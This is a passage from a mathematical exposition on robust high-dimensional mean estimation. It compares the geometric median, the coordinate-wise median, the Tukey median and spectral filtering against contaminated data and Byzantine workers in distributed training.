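For ε = 0.01 and d = 1,000,000, the required sample is about 10 billion points, ignoring the constant and the term in τ, but the weakness appears with far fewer. The geometric median's sampling noise is about √(d/n), which falls below ε√d once n exceeds 1/ε², or 10,000, whatever the dimension. With a million points, the noise is about 1 and the contamination error is 10.1.

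Diakonikolas and colleagues allow the adversary to replace points, but nearly all of the damage to the geometric median comes from the points the adversary adds. The most useful clean points to remove are the 1% that lie furthest in the direction opposite to the attack. Each of them contributes only about 0.003 of a vote in that direction, and removing them all shifts the estimate by about another 0.03.

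### Discarding points by distance

Perhaps the simplest alternative is to discard every point beyond some distance from the centre and average the rest. According to the University of Washington lecture notes, this method and the geometric median both fail because they rely on the lengths of high-dimensional vectors.

The cut-off must be at least about √d to keep the clean points. An adversary can then place all the added points just inside it, in a single direction, and move the average by about ε√d. This works even if the analyst knows the true mean and measures distances from it.

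A stricter cut-off makes the problem worse. The clean points' distances from the center vary so little that a slightly smaller radius excludes most of them, while the adversary only has to move the added points in by the same small amount to keep them inside the cut-off.

| Cut-off distance (ε = 0.01, d = 1,000,000) | Clean points kept | Added points as a share of those kept | Error of the average |
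|---|---|---|---|
| 1,002 | 99.8% | 1.0% | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.0% | 19.8 |
| 999 | 7.9% | 11.4% | 114 |

A distance rule does limit the harm any single point can do, and Diakonikolas and Kane use one to remove extreme outliers before the main method starts.

Distance from the true mean cannot separate half-normal points from clean ones. In practice, the analyst has to measure from an estimated centre, which the attack has already moved. The clean points are still about 1,000 from the geometric median, but the half-normal points are only about 994 from it, so a rule that discards the furthest points would discard clean ones first.

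A careful analyst might notice a group of points that are all 6 units too close to the estimate. An adversary who knows which centre the analyst will use can prevent this by making each added point about 0.6% longer. The added points then lie about 1,000 units from the estimate, like the clean points, and the geometric median is still off by 8.0.

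## Is the growth with dimension avoidable?

The growth with dimension is avoidable. For standard normal data, the lower limit on the contamination error is about 1.25ε in every dimension d, and several estimators come close to it.

### The part of the error that nobody can avoid

Suppose an analyst knows that the clean data come from one of two standard normal distributions, shifted so that their means are 2a apart, and must work out which one. In one dimension, the two bell curves cross halfway between the means, with the first curve higher to the left of the crossing and the second higher to the right.

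The adversary adds points on the right if the clean data come from the first distribution and on the left if they come from the second, just enough to raise the lower curve to the height of the other. Either way, the observed data follow the higher of the two curves at every location, scaled down so that the total probability is 1. The analyst therefore has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is at least a distance *a* from one of the two means.

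The area under the higher curve is 2Φ(a), so after scaling, the clean data make up a share 1/(2Φ(a)) of the whole. Setting this equal to 1 − ε gives

Φ(a) = 1/(2(1 − ε)).

The largest shift of the ordinary median satisfies the same equation, so a is 0.0127 at ε = 0.01, and the median reaches the limit in one dimension. In d dimensions, the two means can differ along one axis and agree in every other coordinate. The other coordinates then don't help identify the true mean, so the calculation stays the same. Diakonikolas and colleagues give this proof in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* for an adversary who only adds points. The limit doubles to about 2.5ε if the adversary can also remove points.

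When the clean data spread more in some directions than in others, Lai and colleagues give the limit as order ε times the square root of the largest directional variance. The two medians' errors scale with the square root of the total variance instead, so they exceed the limit by a factor of roughly the square root of the effective rank.

### Checking every direction

The coordinate-wise median confines the true mean to a small cube around the estimate, but in a million dimensions its corners are 12.7 units from its centre. Checking one more direction can rule out a corner. In the half-normal example, the ordinary median of the data projected onto the diagonal is 0.0127, while the coordinate-wise median lies 12.4 units along the same diagonal.

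The **Tukey median**, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, takes all directions into account. It is the location with the greatest *depth*. The depth of a location y is the smallest share of the data points that a flat boundary through y can leave on one side. A location outside the cloud of points has depth zero, and the centre of a symmetric cloud has depth one half.

Its error on standard normal data does not grow with d. Any boundary through the true mean has half of the clean points on each side, so the true mean has depth at least (1 − ε)/2. Now take a location at distance r from the true mean, and draw the boundary at right angles to the line between them. The far side contains a share 1 − Φ(r) of the clean points and, at worst, all the added ones. The depth of this location is therefore at most

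(1 − ε)(1 − Φ(r)) + ε.

The Tukey median is at least as deep as the true mean, so this quantity must be at least (1 − ε)/2. Rearranging gives Φ(r) ≤ 1/2 + ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.01, r is at most 0.0253, about twice the limit.

With n points instead of unlimited data, the share of points on each side of a boundary differs from its expected value by at most about √(d/n), for all boundaries at once. The total error is then of order ε + √(d/n). The University of Washington notes prove this for the stronger adversary who replaces points. The second term is the error the average would have on clean data.

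However, the Tukey median is hard to compute. The same notes cite a proof that finding it for an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard, so it is very unlikely that any algorithm can do so in time polynomial in n and d. Trying directions one by one doesn't help, because the number needed to cover them all grows exponentially with d. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) reports that the known shortcuts become much less accurate as d grows. It also quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that recent robust methods seemed unable to handle even a 2,000 by 50 table of data.

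The exhaustive approach is feasible when there are only a few dimensions. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* describes a version that takes the ordinary median along each of a dense set of directions. Each median confines the true mean to a slab about 2.5ε thick. The slabs overlap in a region with a diameter of about 2.5ε, and by a classical theorem this region fits inside a ball of radius 1.77ε in any dimension. The estimate is the centre of that ball.

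### What the variance reveals

Measuring variance can avoid the search. If a few added points move the average a long way, they must lie far out in some direction, which increases the variance in that direction.

Suppose the added points move the average by a distance δ in some direction. They make up only a share ε of the data, so their own average must lie δ/ε from the true mean. The variance of a mixture of two groups is the weighted average of the variances within the groups, plus ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance between the group averages. Even if the added points have no spread of their own, the variance in this direction is therefore at least

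(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)(δ/ε)² = (1 − ε)(1 + δ²/ε).

To move the average by 1 with 1% of the points, the adversary has to raise the variance from 1 to about 100. (Lai and colleagues write the same decomposition for the whole covariance matrix, although their printed formula has the mean of all the data where the mean of the clean points belongs.)

Conversely, if the variance is at most λ in every direction, the average is within √(ε(λ/(1 − ε) − 1)) of the true mean. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1.05, this bound is 0.025 in any number of dimensions. An analyst who knows that clean data would have variance 1 can therefore bound the average's error without knowing the true mean.

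The direction of largest variance is easy to compute, unlike the most suspicious boundary for the Tukey median. This direction is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard numerical methods find without trying the directions one by one.

### Spectral filtering step by step

Diakonikolas and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm in 2016, in the work published as *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. **Spectral filtering** repeats the following steps:

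1. Discard any points that are absurdly far from the rest.
2. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction of largest variance. If that variance is close enough to the value for clean data, return the average and stop.
4. Otherwise, project all the points onto this direction and find a distance from the average beyond which there are clearly more points than clean data would put there.
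5. Remove the points beyond that distance and go back to step 2.

The excess variance in step 3 can only come from added points, so step 4 can always find a suitable distance. Most of the points beyond that distance are added ones, so each round leaves the data cleaner. The filter usually removes some clean points too, but too few to move the average much.

In the half-normal example, the added points have variance 0.36 along the diagonal, and their average lies 798 from the true mean. With unlimited data, the variance along the diagonal is

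0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.36 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 798², or about 6,300,

where clean data would give 1. In every direction perpendicular to the diagonal it is 0.99, so step 3 picks out the diagonal, along which the two groups are far apart. *Being Robust* adds some slack to the distance in step 4, because the attack has already moved the average from which the filter measures. Here the slack is about 24, far too little to protect the added points. A single round can remove all of them and keep practically every clean point, so the contamination error falls from 8.0 to almost nothing.

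A better-informed adversary would place the added points where clean points also occur. At ε = 0.01, added points stand out from the clean ones if they are much more than √(2 log(1/ε)), or about 3, standard deviations from the mean (using natural logarithms). Placing all of them at that distance in one direction moves the average by about 0.03. The filter's guaranteed error is therefore of order ε√(log(1/ε)). The stopping rule gives the same rate. The filter accepts an excess variance of order ε log(1/ε), and setting δ²/ε equal to this gives δ = ε√(log(1/ε)).

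A variant in the 2016 work gives each point a weight instead of removing points, and searches for weights that bring the variance close to 1 in every direction. It needed fewer samples than the original analysis of the filter required, but relied on a slow optimisation method.

### A second algorithm from 2016

Lai and colleagues independently published a method whose error is of order ε√(log d). Their method also starts from the covariance matrix, but it does not rely on the single direction of largest variance, because an adversary can create that variance with decoys. These are two groups of added points on opposite sides of the mean, placed so that they don't move the average. The rest of the added points can then shift the average in a perpendicular direction where the variance is smaller. Spectral filtering handles decoys by removing them and recomputing the direction of largest variance.

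Lai and colleagues instead first restrict the points to a ball of radius order √d, then rank d perpendicular directions by variance and split them into an upper and a lower half. If the average has moved by δ within the lower half, some direction there must have an excess variance of about δ²/ε. Each of the d/2 directions in the upper half must have at least about as much, so the total excess is at least about (d/2)(δ²/ε). But the added points are a share ε of the data and lie within order √d of the centre, so they add at most order εd to the total variance. Therefore δ is at most of order ε, and the average is accurate enough for the lower half.

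The algorithm then repeats this within the upper half. After about log₂ d rounds, or 20 in a million dimensions, only one direction remains, and the algorithm uses the ordinary median there. Each round adds an error of order ε in directions perpendicular to those of earlier rounds, so by the Pythagorean theorem the total error is of order ε√(log d).

| Estimator | Order of worst-case error | Factor multiplying ε, d = 1,000,000 | Factor multiplying ε, d = 1,000,000,000 |
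|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise and geometric medians | ε√d | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Lai and colleagues | ε√(log d) | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Spectral filtering | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Tukey median | ε | 1 | 1 |

The factors are for ε = 0.01 and leave out constants, which differ between the methods. The last three rows could therefore rank in a different order in practice, but no plausible constant would close the gap between them and the first row.

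### How the algorithms performed

In *Being Robust*, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested both algorithms on normal data in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 points per dimension and ε = 0.1. They measured how much further each estimate was from the true mean than the average of the clean points was. For the ordinary average, the geometric median and two other simple methods, this excess grew with the dimension. Spectral filtering almost matched the average of the clean points, and the method of Lai and colleagues came second, well ahead of the rest. The pattern was the same for every non-trivial kind of added points they tried.

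The experiments confirm the theory over a modest range of dimensions, but the filter needed tuning first. In many realistic scenarios, a direct implementation of the 2016 version removed no outliers because its thresholds were too conservative. Diakonikolas and colleagues adjusted the thresholds until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected share of bad points, which requires a reasonable guess of ε. Measuring distances from the median of the projected points instead of their average also reduced the error.

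In a second experiment, they added noise to genetic data from nearly 1,400 Europeans, reduced to 20 dimensions. In the original data, the two directions of largest variance roughly reproduce a map of Europe. The added points destroyed the map, and a version of the filter designed for covariance matrices largely restored it. But the filter also removed some real people, especially from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data contained only four people from Turkey, and a filter that relies on variance cannot distinguish a small group of real people from a small group of added points.

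### What changes when the adversary can only add points

The filter's guarantee holds even against an adversary who replaces points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* shows that if the adversary can only add points, a polynomial-time algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor and achieve error of order ε. The adversary may inspect the clean points first. With enough data and computing time, this algorithm attains the 1.77ε guarantee mentioned earlier.

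Their algorithm examines many directions together. A clean point may well lie three standard deviations from the mean in one direction, but it is very unlikely to lie that far out in many perpendicular directions at once. The algorithm finds all the directions where the variance is slightly too high. If there are more than order log(1/ε) of them, it uses the points' combined distance across these directions to identify the added points and filter them out.

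If there are fewer, it uses the slab method in those directions and takes the average in all the others, where the variance argument guarantees an error of order ε. The slab method takes time exponential in the number of directions, but with only order log(1/ε) directions, that time is a power of 1/ε.

Removing clean points would undermine this approach, because it lowers the variance and added points can then raise it back to normal. At ε = 0.01, for example, an adversary can pick a direction, remove the lowest 1% of the clean points along it and place the replacements about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. The average moves by 0.053, but the variance in that direction stays very close to 1. With additions alone, an average that passes the same test can be off by only about 0.01.

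An ordinary median along the attacked direction would be off by less than 0.053, but the analyst cannot identify that direction from the covariance matrix. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* cites a 2017 result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart suggesting that this obstacle is not specific to variance. The result concerns *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions they choose. Any such algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to achieve an error of lower order than ε√(log(1/ε)) against replacement. The result covers a broad class of methods but not all of them, so it is strong evidence, but not proof, that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the logarithmic factor under replacement.

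The improvement to order ε also depends on the shape of the clean data. Cutting the top 1% off a standard normal distribution lowers its mean to −0.027, and cutting off the bottom 1% instead raises it to 0.027. An adversary can turn either distribution back into the standard normal by adding the missing tail, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.027 for both. The logarithmic factor is therefore unavoidable, even in one dimension and with additions alone, if the analyst knows only that the clean data have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

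### Estimates that do not depend on the axes

Spectral filtering requires knowing something about how the clean data spread. A variance of 6,300 is suspicious only because the analyst expects 1. *Being Robust* shows that if the analyst knows only that the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, a filter with a looser stopping rule has error of order √ε. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that error is 0.1 instead of about 0.02, but it still does not grow with d.

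Sometimes even an upper bound is unavailable, for instance when the coordinates are measured in unrelated units. A natural choice is then an affine-equivariant estimator, whose estimate transforms along with the data even when the data are stretched unevenly. *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation* (Chen and Cherapanamjeri, 2023) proves that this requirement brings back a factor of √d. The paper measures error by *Mahalanobis distance*, which expresses the error in each direction in units of the clean data's standard deviation in that direction. If the clean data need only have a finite covariance matrix, the best possible contamination error in this measure is of order √(dε) instead of √ε. Once ε reaches 1/(d + 1), the error has no bound. With 1% of added points, this happens at 99 dimensions.

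A triangle in the plane shows why. Suppose a third of the data lie at each corner, and an adversary added one of the three groups. If the adversary added the group at corner A, the clean data lie on the line through B and C and have no spread at right angles to it. An estimate off that line is infinitely many standard deviations from the true mean. The same argument applies if the added group is at B or C, and no point lies on all three lines. The argument extends to d dimensions with d + 1 corners and ε = 1/(d + 1).

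The Tukey median is affine-equivariant, and a similar arrangement makes it inaccurate even without added points. Chen and Cherapanamjeri place the clean data on d + 1 corners and make one of them slightly more likely than the others. The Tukey median is then that corner, which lies at least √d/2 standard deviations from the mean, or at least 500 in a million dimensions.

Both examples are far from normal, and the barrier does not apply to normal data. Any normal distribution whose covariance matrix has full rank is a stretched and rotated standard normal, so the Tukey median's error stays of order ε in Mahalanobis distance. For the same problem, Diakonikolas and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates the mean and the covariance matrix together. The total variation distance between its estimated distribution and the true one is at most of order ε(log(1/ε))^(3/2), also independent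 of d.

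## Why do some papers call the geometric median dimension-free?

Robust statisticians and researchers in distributed training describe the geometric median in ways that seem to contradict each other. In *Nearly Minimax Robust Estimator of the Mean Vector*, Bateni, Minasyan and Dalalyan (2022) report that, for normal data, contamination adds a term of order ε²d to its squared error, compared with ε² for the Tukey median. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) credit it with a "dimension-independent robustness guarantee". In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) also call it dimension-independent, but assign a factor of √d to the coordinate-wise median.

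The geometric median's error can correctly be described as dimension-free or as growing with dimension, depending on what it is compared with. Statisticians compare it with the spread of the clean data in the worst single direction. Researchers in distributed training compare it with the typical distance of the clean points from their mean, which itself grows like √d.

### The same error on two scales

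With a million dimensions and 1% added points, the worst-case error of the geometric median is 10.1. A clean point typically lies 1,000 units from the true mean, so the error is about 1% of a typical distance. But the clean data have a standard deviation of only 1 in any single direction, and the best estimators can guarantee an error between 0.0127 and 0.0177. The geometric median's error is 570 to 800 times as large, or √d = 1,000 times ignoring constants.

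| Dimensions d | Error of the geometric median, ε = 0.01 | Share of a clean point's typical distance | Multiple of the best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0% | 6 to 8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 57 to 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.1 | 1.0% | 570 to 800 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 319 | 1.0% | 18,000 to 25,000 |

"Dimension-free" describes the third column, and the √d loss describes the fourth.

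Rescaling the data doesn't remove the loss. If we divide every point by 1,000, the clean points lie about 1 unit from their mean and the geometric median is off by only 0.0101. But the best possible error also shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so the ratio of the two errors stays the same. Papers that assume a fixed typical distance while d grows are in effect rescaling the data this way.

A typical distance is the right comparison when the estimate is used only as a rough centre for discarding distant points. Bateni and colleagues use the geometric median this way, then rely on the covariance matrix for the final estimate. Lai and colleagues use the coordinate-wise median for the same purpose.

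### The definitions used in distributed training

In distributed training, many computers, called workers, each compute a gradient on their own data. A gradient has one number for each of the model's d parameters, and a central server normally averages the workers' gradients to decide how to adjust the model. Faulty or hostile workers, called *Byzantine*, can send any vector. Robust aggregation replaces the average with an estimate that tolerates them.

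Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, use a definition of robustness that Allouah and colleagues proposed in 2023. Suppose that f of the n vectors are bad, and let x̄ be the average of the n − f honest ones. An aggregation rule F is robust with coefficient ν if

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ ν × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest vectors).

The inequality must hold for any n vectors and for any choice of which n − f of them are honest. The average in brackets is the total variance of the honest vectors. This variance is about d for standard normal data, so the inequality allows the error to grow like √d even when ν is constant.

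Bolatov and colleagues drop the squares. Their coefficient κ satisfies

‖F − x̄‖ ≤ κ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ over the honest vectors).

They prove this for the geometric median with κ = 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)). The short proof shows why d never appears. Let D be the distance from the geometric median to x̄. Let C be the sum of the honest vectors' distances from x̄, and let B be the same sum for the bad vectors.

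1. By the triangle inequality, an honest vector at distance c from x̄ is at least D − c from the geometric median. A bad vector at distance b from x̄ is at least b − D from it.
2. Adding these up, the distances from the geometric median to all n vectors come to at least (n − f)D − C + B − fD.
3. The distances from x̄ to all n vectors come to C + B. The geometric median has the smallest such sum of any location, so its own sum can't exceed C + B.
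4. Therefore (n − 2f)D ≤ 2C. Dividing by n − 2f and writing C as n − f times the average honest distance gives the stated κ.

The argument uses only distances, so the dimension affects the bound only through the average distance. With 1% bad vectors, κ is 2.02, so in a million dimensions the theorem guarantees an error of at most 2,020 on standard normal data. The largest error that added vectors can actually cause is 10.1. The bound is this loose because it also covers lopsided honest data, for which the geometric median can differ from the average even without an attack (f = 0), when κ is still 2.

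Gaucher and colleagues give ν = 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² for both medians, which is the square of the same coefficient. They acknowledge that the definition "obfuscates the dependency on the dimension".

### Why this definition cannot detect the loss

A better estimator would not score much better under this definition, because Gaucher and colleagues show that no aggregation rule can achieve a ν smaller than f/(n − 2f). A one-dimensional example shows where this bound comes from.

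With 100 workers, one of them bad, 99 might send the value 0 and one the value 1. If the worker who sent 1 is bad, the honest values have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. If the bad worker is instead one of those who sent 0, the honest average is 1/99 and the honest variance is 98/99². Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 1/99², which is 1/98 of the variance. So ν can't be below 1/98, and no rule can guarantee an error below about 10% of the root-mean-square distance of the honest values from their average.

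If that distance is 1,000, the limit is about 101, which is ten times the geometric median's error on standard normal data in a million dimensions. The limit is so high because the definition has to allow for honest vectors that vary only along one line. An estimator can do far better when the variation is divided among a million directions, even though the average distance is the same.

Something similar happens when the definition is applied to training. Gaucher and colleagues assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most G² at the best possible model, with an allowance for larger differences elsewhere. Their bounds then contain G and not d, but G² grows in proportion to d if every additional parameter adds some variation between workers. They note that the known lower limits on the training error come from one-dimensional examples, so these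 limits can't show whether a method's error has to increase as G grows with d.

### A definition that exposes it

In an appendix, Gaucher and colleagues replace the total variance by the operator norm of the honest vectors' covariance matrix, which is the largest directional variance:

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ ν × (largest directional variance of the honest vectors).

Under this definition, the geometric median's coefficient is no longer dimension-free. On standard normal data the largest directional variance is 1, so in a million dimensions ν must be at least 10.1², or 102, for the geometric median and at least 160 for the coordinate-wise median. The Covariance-Agnostic Filter, a variant of spectral filtering, achieves ν of order f/(n − 2f) in any number of dimensions, which is about 0.01 here before constants.

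Gaucher and colleagues say that the change can improve a guarantee by up to a factor of √d. They use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at most √d times the largest eigenvalue. This would give a factor of √d in the *squared* error. Comparing the variances directly gives a larger factor, because the total variance can be d times the largest directional variance. The squared error can therefore improve by a factor of d, and the error itself by √d.

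The number of workers also limits how much switching definitions can improve the error bound. The covariance matrix in this definition comes from the n − f honest vectors actually received, which can vary in at most n − f − 1 independent directions. Their total variance is therefore at most n − f − 1 times their largest directional variance, whatever d is. With 17 honest workers, the bound improves by at most a factor of 4, even for a model with a billion parameters. With 1,000 honest workers, the factor is at most about 32.

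With few workers, sampling noise is also large. If 3 of 20 workers are bad and the gradients are normal with equal spread in all directions, the average of the 17 honest gradients is about 0.24√d from the true mean. An attack on the geometric median adds roughly 0.18√d. So in a single training step, the contamination error is no larger than the noise in the honest average. That may be part of why researchers in this field measure errors against typical distances. The full loss of √d appears only when the server combines many more vectors, for instance when it treats the gradient of every training example as a separate point.

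### Does the coordinate-wise median deserve its extra √d?

Bolatov and colleagues give the coordinate-wise median a coefficient of 2√d(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is √d times that of the geometric median. The extra factor comes from their method of proof, and a slightly different argument removes it, though they describe the factor as a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules under definitions without squares.

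Both arguments start from a single coordinate, where the two medians are the same and their error is at most κ₀ = 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average absolute deviation of the honest values.

Bolatov and colleagues sum this inequality over all d coordinates. The left-hand side becomes the sum of the absolute errors, which is at least as large as the Euclidean error. The right-hand side becomes the average, over the honest vectors, of the sum of their absolute deviations. This sum can be √d times the Euclidean length of the same deviations, so converting it to Euclidean length introduces the √d.

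Now keep the coordinates separate instead. For each honest vector, let aᵢ be the vector xᵢ − x̄ with all its minus signs removed. It has the same length as xᵢ − x̄. The single-coordinate inequality states that every coordinate of the error is, in absolute value, at most κ₀ times the same coordinate of the average of the aᵢ. The length of the error is therefore at most κ₀ times the length of that average. By the triangle inequality, the length of an average of vectors is at most the average of their lengths, so

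‖F − x̄‖ ≤ κ₀ × (the average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖ over the honest vectors).

This is exactly their definition, with the same coefficient as for the geometric median and no √d. It also agrees with Gaucher and colleagues' list, in which the two medians have equal coefficients under the squared definition.

The published coefficient is valid but much larger than necessary. In one experiment, Bolatov and colleagues train a network with about 109,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using 20 workers, 3 of them bad. Their formula gives κ = 803 for the coordinate-wise median, while the argument above gives 2.43. Their convergence theorem contains an error term of 4κζ that never shrinks, where ζ bounds the typical difference between the workers' true gradients. For this network, the smaller κ reduces that term from about 3,200ζ to 9.7ζ.

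The correction shows that neither definition gives a reason to prefer one median to the other, though it doesn't make the coordinate-wise median any more accurate. On standard normal data with ε = 0.01, the worst-case error is 1.0% of a typical distance for the geometric median and 1.3% for the coordinate-wise median. Both are hundreds of times the best possible error when d is a million. Tripathi and colleagues warn that an attack on a coordinate-wise rule can be small in every coordinate yet large overall, and they recommend the geometric median where treating coordinates separately is untenable. But the same kind of attack moves the geometric median about 80% as far as it moves the coordinate-wise median.

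### Effective rank

So far the clean data have mostly had equal variance in all directions. When the variances differ, d overstates the loss, and the **effective rank** r replaces it. r is the total variance divided by the largest directional variance, and it lies between 1 and d. For the stretched square from the first section, r is 10/9, or about 1.1, even though d is 2. Minsker and Strawn can accurately call their bounds for the geometric median independent of d, because their formulas explicitly use the total variance instead.

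For normal data, the coordinate-wise median's worst-case error is exactly √r times the lower limit for any estimator. The geometric median's is about 0.8√r times that limit when ε is small and r is large. Bateni and colleagues list the squared contamination error of both medians as ε²d, with the largest directional variance set to 1. When the adversary can only add points to normal data, ε²r is more accurate.

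How large r is depends on how quickly the variances fall off. Suppose we order the directions from most to least variable, and the variance in direction i is i^(−a). With a = 0 all directions vary equally. With a = 0.5 the hundredth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with a = 1 it has a hundredth. Since the first variance is 1, r is simply the sum

r = 1 + 2^(−a) + 3^(−a) + … + d^(−a).

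When a is below 1, this sum grows roughly like d^(1−a)/(1 − a). When a = 1, it grows like the natural logarithm of d, and when a is above 1, it stays bounded as d grows.

| Exponent a | Effective rank r, d = 1,000,000,000 | √r | Worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000,000 | 31,600 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 63,200 | 250 | 3.2 |
| 0.87 | 107 | 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.6 | 0.058 |
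| 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.025 |

The best possible error is between 0.013 and 0.018 in every row. With a billion parameters, the coordinate-wise median's error may therefore be far above this or close to it, depending on an exponent between 0 and 1.3.

At low effective rank, the medians can be competitive with spectral filtering. If the analyst knows only an upper bound on the clean variances, the filter's guarantee is of order √ε, which is 0.1 at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants. The coordinate-wise median has a smaller error than that on normal data when a is 1. This comparison somewhat favors the median, because the filter's guarantee also covers skewed data, while the median's error here applies only to normal data.

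A small r does not fix another weakness of the geometric median: its error is about ε × √(total variance) in whichever direction the adversary chooses, even if the clean data hardly vary in that direction. With a = 1 and a billion dimensions, an attack along the least variable direction moves the geometric median by about 0.047. That is small compared with the overall spread, but it is about 1,500 standard deviations of the clean data in the attacked direction. The example of Lai and colleagues is the extreme case, because the clean data have no spread at all in the attacked direction.

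### Measured spectra of gradients

The exponents 0.87 and 1.3 in the table come from measurements on small neural networks. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, held a network's parameters fixed and computed its gradient on many small random batches of training examples. They then tested whether the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions, fall off as a power of their rank.

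They did, apart from slight deviations among the largest. For LeNet, a small image-recognition network, the fitted exponent was between 1.26 and 1.43, depending on the images and on whether the network had been trained. For a simpler network with two fully connected layers, using handwritten digits, it was about 0.87 before and after training. *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning* (2022) also reports a power law for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, at various batch sizes.

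Batching does not change r, the ratio of total variance to the largest variance in any direction, because averaging a batch of independent examples divides the variance in every direction by the batch size.

The version of LeNet that Xie and colleagues trained on small photographs has 62,006 parameters, so √d is about 249. If the power law holds for all the eigenvalues, √r is only about 2. Judging by its threshold, their test appears to cover only about the first thousand eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues are in descending order, so even if all the remaining ones were as large as the thousandth, √r would be at most about 3.8. On normal data with this spectrum, the coordinate-wise median's contamination error would therefore be at most about four times the theoretical minimum.

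The result for the fully connected network is less reassuring, since r keeps growing with d when the exponent is below 1. With an exponent of 0.87, √r is about 5 for 100,000 parameters and 10 for a billion, assuming the exponent stays the same at the larger size. That assumption should be measured before anyone relies on it, because small changes in the exponent have large effects on √r, which would be 250 with an exponent of 0.5.

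For language models the evidence is less direct. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) studies training with differential privacy, which adds random noise to gradients so that the finished model reveals little about any single example. Large pretrained models performed well despite this noise, although theory suggested it should do more damage in larger models. The paper's explanation is that a few principal components account for most of the gradients during fine-tuning, which suggests a low effective rank. But gradients collected during fine-tuning also differ because the model changes, so they may not show how individual gradients are spread at any one moment.

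Tripathi and colleagues base their defence on the related idea that the combined updates of honest workers over successive rounds stay close to a low-dimensional surface. These updates are averages, and averaging removes much of the variation between workers that determines r.

Direct measurements are therefore few. The exponents above come from networks that are tiny by current standards, and they describe random batches from a single dataset. Workers who hold different kinds of data, such as hospitals with different patients, could produce a quite different spectrum. To calculate how much accuracy the medians lose for a model with billions of parameters, one would have to measure the total variance and the largest directional variance of the gradients being combined, neither of which requires the full covariance matrix.

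## What changes when the clean data are skewed or few?

When the clean data are normal, the median and the mean are the same, so with unlimited data any error comes from the adversary. When the data are skewed, a median can differ from the mean even without an adversary. With few points, sampling noise can hide most of the difference between a good estimator and a bad one.

### Medians of skewed data

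An exponential distribution with mean 1 has variance 1 and a long tail to the right. Its median is log 2, or 0.693. If the clean data have d independent coordinates with this distribution, the coordinate-wise median underestimates the mean by 0.307 in every coordinate. The total error is 0.307√d, or 307 in a million dimensions, and more data does not reduce it. An adversary who supplies 1% of the points changes this error only slightly, raising it to 317 by placing them far to the left or lowering it to 297 by placing them far to the right.

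A median always lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so this bias cannot exceed the square root of the total variance, which is 1,000 here. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give an example that reaches this limit. Each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0, but the median of an odd number of points must be +1 or −1. With a million such coordinates, the coordinate-wise median is exactly 1,000 from the true mean, however many points there are.

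The geometric median does far better on the exponential data. As a weighted average, it gives each point a weight of one divided by its distance r from the estimate. Let z be a clean point minus the true mean, so that each coordinate of z has mean 0, variance 1 and average cube 2. The squared length of z is d plus the sum of the terms z_k² − 1, so to first order

1/r ≈ (1/√d) × (1 − [(z₁² − 1) + … + (z_d² − 1)]/(2d)).

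A large z_j puts the point slightly farther from the center and makes its weight slightly smaller. The resulting bias in coordinate j is the average of the product of z_j and this weight. The other coordinates are independent of z_j and drop out, which leaves −(average of z_j³)/(2d), or −1/d. Over d coordinates the error is √d × 1/d = 1/√d, which is 0.001 in a million dimensions.

| Estimator (d = 1,000,000, unlimited data) | Normal, no adversary | Normal, ε = 0.01 | Exponential, no adversary | Exponential, ε = 0.01 |
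|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 12.7 | 307 | 317 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, 1% at each end | 0 | 27.2 | 37 | 47 |
| Geometric median | 0 | 10.1 | 0.001 | 10.1 |

Minsker and Strawn prove a general limit on the distance between the mean and the geometric median. It is at most the square root of the total variance, and also at most

√(largest directional variance) × (root mean square of 1/r)/(mean of 1/r).

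The fraction is at least 1, so this limit is also at least 1 for the exponential data, although the true distance is 0.001. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the distance does not keep growing with d. Minsker and Strawn show that, for independent coordinates with bounded densities, the fraction stays below a constant once the effective rank is at least 4.

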